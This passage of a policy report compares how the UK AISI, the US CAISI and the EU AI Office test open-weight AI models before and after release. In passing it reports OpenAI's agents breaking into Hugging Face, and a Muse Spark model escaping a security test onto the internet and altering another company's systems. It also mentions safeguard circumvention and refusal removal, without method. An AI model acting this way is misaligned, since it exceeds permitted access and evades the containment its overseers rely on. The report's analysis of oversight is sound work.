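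Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such an attack. The filtered models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The models were less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, so the result may not hold for the largest open-weight models.

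The study is good evidence of AISI's technical depth. AISI's researchers have run the kind of tampering test that a mandated evaluator of open-weight models would need, though AISI did not report one on GLM-5.2. The safeguard they studied has to be in place before training begins. An evaluator that receives a finished model a few weeks before publication can find that it is missing, but adding it would mean retraining the model.

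### Proposals for legislation

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that AISI's expertise makes it the natural regulator. The government has still not introduced a bill, and an official update on AI of 7 September 2026 listed none. Three days earlier, in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

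On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further, prohibiting artificial superintelligence and restricting its "precursors". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to British security by overriding or evading human authorities. The bill had no government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged it unlikely to advance far beyond the second reading planned for 13 November.

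The government itself plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to operators harmed by an AI system.

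Pressure from Parliament then became more specific. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification, a power to stop development or release, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases such as open weights.

AISI's testing was still voluntary as of 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke at length about AI risk but did not announce a frontier AI bill. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion in the G20.

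### What statutory powers would change

In June, a peer argued in the Lords that AISI should be able to delay or prevent the launch of a model based on its test results. The peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister replied that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies on the risks, and that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with them.

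That answer is weak for open-weight models because a regulator of hospitals or banks cannot withdraw published weights. A power to delay publication would give AISI's findings an effect that advice to companies does not have.

A British statutory power would have limited reach, however, because it would work best against developers with staff, customers or assets in the UK. A Chinese company with none of these could publish its weights on an American platform regardless of AISI's orders. A duty to submit models before offering them in Britain would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there. A statutory demand for the model might have forced Anthropic to choose between obeying British law and complying with a White House request. Statutory powers would help more when companies themselves withhold models, as they did in 2024.

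Opponents of such powers fear that developers would cooperate less with an enforcer. De Zoete attributes AISI's range of tests to its "trusted relationships". Developers on good terms with an evaluator can share more than the model itself, such as versions without filters and explanations of how they trained it. A law can require these, but a reluctant company can supply the minimum and dispute each request. Less cooperation would also affect open-weight testing, which relies on closed models for comparison.

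But voluntary access has drawbacks too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. AISI's good relations also did not prevent the interruption in September. The objection is therefore a reason to write access rules carefully and keep voluntary cooperation alongside them, rather than to do without powers altogether.

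A second objection is that enforcement could narrow AISI's research. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes its staff as scientists, not politicians. A regulator's tests have to meet deadlines and be predictable enough for companies to prepare for them and for courts to review them. Research such as *Deep Ignorance* is slower and may fail. If the same people did both, urgent enforcement cases would probably take priority over research.

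AISI has never had enforcement powers, so its record does not show how they would affect its research. That research is already not entirely free, because ministers chose which risks AISI should study. Parliament could protect it by giving AISI a right to obtain and test models while a separate regulator decides whether to delay a release. The single regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants could take that role. AISI would then make no enforcement decisions, though developers would still know that its findings could be used against them. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to question AISI's conclusions.

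A statute could also make AISI more accountable. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September that his committee's July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. One scheduling dispute proves little, but a body that could delay a company's product would need firmer duties to Parliament.

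### The private assurance market

Alongside AISI, the government wants private firms to check AI systems. Westminster Brief reports that Narayan has described the policy as having three parts: expertise inside government through AISI, a wider AI assurance sector, and regulation where people use AI. Assurance covers work as different as checking a recruitment tool for bias and testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

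DSIT set out its plans for this market in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It considered accrediting assurance firms but judged this premature, because the standards for assessing them were still immature. DSIT chose to start with individual professionals instead. A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics for them, and later steps would prepare for their certification or registration.

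The caution is reasonable, since accreditation against vague standards could give weak firms an official endorsement. But a code of ethics does not show that an evaluator can remove a model's safeguards and measure what it can then do. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties, under which a firm could qualify to test cyber capability without qualifying in biology. Britain has no such programme for frontier models, so if a law soon required evaluation before release, there would be no accredited firms to designate, and the government would probably have to rely on AISI at first.

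## The US centre at NIST

The American counterpart to AISI is the centre at NIST that tested GLM-5.2. Like AISI, it dates from 2023 and needs developers' consent to see a model before release, but it has far less money and politicians have interfered with it more openly.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the centre's duties. CAISI is to help write guidelines and voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks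 and biological and chemical weapons. It is also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and malign influence in the adversaries' systems, coordinate testing with other agencies, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The centre's politics changed more than its testing when it was renamed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes its core function as largely the same as before. As the Safety Institute, it had already tested unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart.

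President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the change as recent on 28 October. On 24 November the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the six duties of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre had gained no power to compel anyone. Most of its published work, including the GLM-5.2 assessment, carries the earlier name, CAISI.

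Some of these duties fit awkwardly with evaluation. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government and has to help ensure American dominance of international standards, so it has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones. AISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions to CAISI's about GLM-5.2, which is some reassurance that this stake did not distort its results. No such comparison is possible for a model that only CAISI has tested.

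### Agreements with five developers

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had had agreements since 2024, renegotiated them to match the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put CAISI in charge of AI evaluations related to national security. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all the major frontier laboratories, though the list leaves out Meta.

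By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to the Commerce Department. That is a lot for a small centre, but the total does not show how thorough the tests were or how many of the models were open-weight. NIST's list of the centre's news in June 2026 included only a handful of evaluations, among them tests of DeepSeek's models, so outsiders can't judge most of the work.

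CAISI has no permanent basis in statute, and its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers. A developer that declines one breaks no law, and CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or correct a fault. The five companies that have signed agreements are all American, so CAISI had to wait for Z.ai to publish GLM-5.2 before testing it.

The government has more influence as a customer. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. A bad result could keep a model out of federal agencies, but it would not stop the developer from publishing the weights.

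### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. It sets no threshold for biological or chemical capabilities, which CAISI tests.

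The order required the same agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

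The wait before public release can be longer than 30 days, because public release usually follows the partners' access, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Press reports often overlook this and describe the 30 days as a review before public release. A draft that Trump refused to sign in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

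The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. But the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies on 4 August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

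Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from anonymous sources. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes a review in secure computing environments, with both the tests and the framework classified. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), people familiar with the framework said it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. They expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not to Meta or Musk's company. They also warned that developers and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

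### Whether the review is voluntary

The order that Trump signed does not create a mandatory review, but reports conflict on whether developers have to take part. Ramkumar, for example, writes that some companies "would have to voluntarily submit" their models. Part of the confusion dates from May, when the press reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review.

The review is voluntary under the order, and a separate clause bars interpreting the section as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Fenwick finds no enforcement mechanism and no penalty for a developer that opts out.

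Developers may still feel they have little choice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from another law firm, Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form", and a commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, calls the review mandatory in practice. Fenwick notes that the federal government is an important customer for many AI companies. MacCarthy adds that a company that refuses faces the threat of export controls or some other intervention. Industry executives told Ramkumar's newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework.

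Unlike a legal mandate, the pressure depends on a company selling to the American government or fearing its regulators. It would do little to a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and has no dealings with that government. Developers also have less protection than a good statute would give them, because they cannot read the classified tests in advance or rely on a published procedure to contest a result. The public can't tell whether a given model went through the review.

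### Why open-weight models were left out

The order defines a covered model by its cyber capability, however it is released, so it does not exclude open-weight models. The framework does, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). At the meeting on 4 August, officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's, are also exempt. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the exclusion applies "at least for now".

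The White House did not answer CNN's request for comment, but officials have given some reasons in public. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. That second argument applies to regulating any model, and is not a reason for a voluntary review to cover closed models but not open ones.

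Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models do not yet match the best American closed models. If so, a review aimed at the most capable models can start with the closed ones. But GLM-5.2 trailed by only four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests. An open-weight model that reaches the NSA's threshold a few months after a closed one would be about as dangerous as the closed model had been, and its developer could not recall it. Defenders would have had those months to repair their systems, which would reduce the added risk but not remove it.

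Politics probably played a part as well. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association to stop export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials had suggested these restrictions because they suspected Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American ones. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks that exempting them from safety reviews went too far.

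A voluntary review needs the developer's cooperation, and a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. This practical problem could also justify leaving out Chinese models, but not American ones. Officials have not been reported as giving this reason.

Meta's Muse Spark models show how arbitrary the distinction between open and closed models can be. A testing vendor's mistake let the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision gives Meta no reason to test 1.2 less rigorously than 1.1.

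Defenders of the exemption argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by training them further or by using their answers to train another model. MacCarthy understates the difference, because a closed model's provider can intervene. A better answer is that the NSA's benchmarks measure cyber capability, so users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards is no reason to exempt it from those benchmarks.

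MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail evaluation and to enforce the ban through platforms such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies. The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American users while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach offshore facilities and proposes cooperation with China. Peng's objection applies mainly to a ban after publication. If an American developer submitted its model for evaluation before publication, a bad result could still lead it to keep the weights private.

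Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and competes with cheaper open ones, so it could profit from such a rule, though that does not make the safety argument wrong. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the companies that saw the framework early were mostly large, and open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. If the exemption ends, the large closed developers will know the rules better than the companies newly subject to them.

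CAISI can still get access to open-weight models in other ways. It can test any published model, and an American developer could offer it an open-weight model before release under a voluntary agreement, though the administration's review does nothing to encourage such offers.

### Political control of staff and findings

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, to resign after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

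A director's ties to a developer are a reasonable concern for an evaluator, and a statute could set rules on shareholdings and recent employment. But the reported concern was about one company that the administration was quarrelling with, not about developers in general. His successors will also know from his quick removal that they need the White House's approval to stay.

In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials thought the order had given a new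 group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, two weeks before the framework's deadline. Officials may have lifted the halt early or allowed an exception. On 24 November, the centre's page still listed the assessment but included no rule on what CAISI may publish. Later findings made public, on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also concerned Chinese open-weight models. The three cases are consistent with a practice of publishing results on foreign models and keeping those on American ones inside the government, but they are too few to establish it.

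Such secrecy does limited harm when a model is already public, because private evaluators can run their own tests, as they did with GLM-5.2. It matters much more before release. If CAISI found a serious danger in an unreleased American model and officials suppressed the finding, outsiders could not discover it until the weights were public.

OpenAI has told officials that CAISI is important and should keep its power, and in a policy blueprint it asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI knows CAISI's tests at first hand, so its praise is some evidence of the centre's technical skill. But it might also prefer a civilian evaluator without enforcement powers to a security agency, so its support is weaker evidence of CAISI's independence.

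Control has since moved further towards the White House. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. It reports to him and his chief of staff. He named four leaders, none of them from NIST or the Commerce Department: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the chief technology officer of the Department of War and the head of the federal personnel office.

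### Money and reliance on private capacity

CAISI has roughly $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, to cover staff, computing power and new tests for five developers' unreleased models and for foreign models. It gets part of what it needs from private organisations.

In February 2026 NIST looked for companies that could host and run open-weight models for CAISI. Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that NIST wanted vendors that could set up newly released models quickly, verify that they ran correctly, increase capacity at short notice and keep no data from the tests. The last condition matters because a vendor that stored CAISI's questions could leak them to developers, who might then train models on them. NIST expected to award a contract by the middle of the year, but the notice was only a market survey, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

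The services in the notice would help CAISI test more models soon after their release. But NIST asked for hosting and inference, which means running a model as it is, and not for the computing power to train modified versions.

CAISI also develops tests with private partners. It has research agreements with the non-profit OpenMined and with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses. The Scale agreement, announced in February 2025, produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026.

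DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. It uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, rather than openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

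For an open-weight model, the accuracy score is the more important result. It is still only indirect evidence of danger, because a correct answer does not show that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Scale keeps the questions private.

Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and should analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while Scale could build similar tests in any other field. This is a sensible division of labour for a small centre. But Scale also works for private customers, who may include developers of the models under test, so a mandated evaluator would need conflict-of-interest rules for whoever writes its tests. CAISI would also need enough expertise to notice a badly designed test. Government and private evaluation already overlap in the United States, and CAISI would still rely partly on private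 firms if a law made it the mandated evaluator.

### Bills to give CAISI a basis in law

Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that lawmakers had drafted bills to put CAISI into statute but that none had passed. The most detailed text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version of the AI Security and Innovation Act dated 22 June. It would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of enactment. On 24 November CAISI's page did not use that name or mention a statute, which, given the 60-day deadline, suggests that the bill had not become law by early autumn.

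The bill would address some of CAISI's weaknesses. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, about twice the centre's reported funding, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary federal rules on appointments and pay. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

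The director could also publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". That would give the centre stronger grounds to resist an instruction like the one in June. But the bill sets no fixed term for the director and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so an administration that disliked a publication could still replace the director. The centre would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

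The bill could cover open-weight models, because it lets the centre define covered systems according to their characteristics and capabilities. The centre's duties would include evaluating protection against tampering and assessing systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries. But testing agreements would remain voluntary, and developers located in a country the bill treats as a foreign adversary could not sign them. The centre would therefore have no way to get access to a Chinese open-weight model before its publication.

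The bill also denies the director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. If a company gave the centre information, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities, and the centre could not publish it without the company's consent. These limits could encourage developers to share more, but they would also make it hard for another regulator to act on what the centre learned before a release. Other proposals would have CAISI license private evaluators, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent agency in which AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews, as The Straits Times reports. To make the centre a mandated evaluator of open-weight models, Congress would have to require developers to submit them before publication, and it would have to let a regulator use the results.

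## The EU AI Office

The European Union has given a regulator the legal authority that AISI and CAISI lack. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, test it, tell its developer to reduce the risks and fine a developer that refuses. For general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, the Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover open-weight models, but a developer doesn't need the Office's approval before publishing one.

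### Which open-weight models the Act covers

The rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places one on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this includes supplying a model for free as part of a commercial activity.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. An open-weight model whose licence forbids modification therefore does not qualify for the exemption, even though anyone can download it. Under Commission guidelines, the provider must also not monetise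 the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

This relief has little effect on safety testing, because the Act requires testing for dangerous capabilities only from providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable or influential models. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks. An open licence does not remove these duties (*Recital 104*), and open models with systemic risk also lose the relief on documentation.

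Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only part of their parameters at a time. A hypothetical model that used 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, even if the model had 750 billion parameters in total.

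A model below the threshold can still qualify if it has high-impact capabilities, which *Recital 111* defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It is unclear whether GLM-5.2 met this standard in June 2026, because it trailed the best closed models by several months. The Commission's power to designate models is therefore especially important for open-weight releases slightly behind the frontier. Under its guidance, the Commission can consider a model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

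Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission must also keep an up-to-date public list of systemic-risk models.

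People who modify an open-weight model can become providers. CADE reports that the guidelines apply this in particular to modifications that use more than a third of the original training computation, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model at the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so someone who uploads a version without safeguards will usually not have a provider's duties, even though that version may be more dangerous than the one the original provider had to evaluate.

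### From an information request to a recall

The Commission can start by requesting, under Article 91, the documentation that the provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

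Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. If the provider's documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance. Even if the documents are sufficient, it can investigate the systemic risks of a model already classified as having them, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

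Article 92 mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lists weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

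The AI Office's powers to demand access to a model would support the tampering tests that open-weight models most need. The office can threaten to fine a developer that refuses access, whereas AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for it before a release.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These stronger measures must be necessary and appropriate, but they do not require an evaluation. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

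Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with these measures, which the Act calls "requests", withholds information, refuses access or breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three-quarters of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

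This procedure gives companies more protection than the secret American framework does, because they can see the evidence against them and go to court. But it is too slow to stop an open-weight release that is days away.

### Supervision without clearance before release

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly limit evaluations to models already on the market. However, it belongs to a chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could therefore dispute a demand to evaluate an unreleased model. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according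 to the news site Arab48 in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The EU AI Act does not make evaluation by the Commission a condition of release. Providers must notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, but they do not have to submit the weights with the notification or wait for a reply. Providers carry out their own evaluations under Article 55.

Early notice is still useful. Developers plan their computing needs in advance, so they may know before training begins that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations. *Recital 112* describes such notice as especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. Despite this difficulty, the Act requires notification rather than a licence.

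The implementing regulation comes closer to giving the Commission power to stop a release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Discovering that a model is dangerous might not be enough on its own. If a provider had evaluated the model properly, reported the danger and wanted to publish anyway, the Commission would have to argue that the provider's measures to reduce the risk fell short of the Act's requirements, and act before the model was uploaded.

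### Experts whom the Commission appoints

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92. These experts must meet the conditions that *Article 68* sets for members of the scientific panel, which are expertise in AI, independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently and accurately. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 members, and the Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

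The implementing regulation requires the Commission, when judging an expert's independence, to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts the expert has had with the developer under examination or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also consider earlier evaluations done for it. None of these facts automatically disqualifies an expert, which gives the Commission some flexibility in a small field where many private evaluators have worked for developers, but leaves room for disputes. If the Commission applied the test strictly, it could exclude the people with the most experience of unreleased models.

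Experts must declare their interests, keep company information confidential and maintain adequate security. A developer can object to an appointment, but the objection can end the appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This high standard of proof makes it harder for a developer to remove an expert whose findings it fears.

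To find experts, the Commission can publish a call with selection criteria and keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can then choose from the list without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement rules to award a contract.

A listed evaluator would be close to an accredited one, since a public authority would have checked its qualifications, but being listed would not entitle it to clear models for release. It would carry out a particular evaluation for the Commission, which would decide what to do with the results. The arrangement gives the Commission access to private expertise without letting developers choose their own evaluators. The technical depth of the evaluations will depend on whether the best evaluators apply.

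### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers choose their own evaluators under the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter explains how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

The Code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office itself and suitable outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Appendix 3.5 of the final chapter instead calls on signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory does not need an external evaluator if it can show that its model is "similarly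 safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The first exception could be a problem for open-weight models because its comparison between models rests partly on benchmark scores, which do not reflect how a developer releases a model. The AI Office should therefore treat a difference in how models are released as a difference in safety. Otherwise, a developer could have a closed model externally evaluated and later publish the weights of a similar one without another external evaluation.

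The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, since a requirement that nobody can meet would stop releases regardless of risk. But few organisations can run tampering tests on a very large model, so developers might need the exception most often for the riskiest open-weight releases. Developers also have an incentive not to find a suitable evaluator. If the Commission kept a public list of qualified evaluators and their specialties, it could more easily check a developer's claim that none was suitable.

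Before releasing a model, signatories must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that covers external evaluations and the developer's own analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the report as mandatory only for signatories. The Office can use the report to spot missing tests before the weights are public, but not to examine the model itself.

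Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. This could give the Office grounds to expect tampering tests of open-weight models, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. RAND's review suggests that most developers do much less than this.

Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, the French developer of the open-weight Mistral Large 4. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to a Commission statement quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

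Article 53 of the AI Act allows providers to use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until European harmonised standards exist, but only providers that follow those standards get a "presumption of conformity". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the Code's legal effect when it describes this presumption as a strong incentive to sign. Signing still makes compliance easier, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, but the Act does not require it to hire an external evaluator.

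### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office would use its formal powers if the dialogues were not enough.

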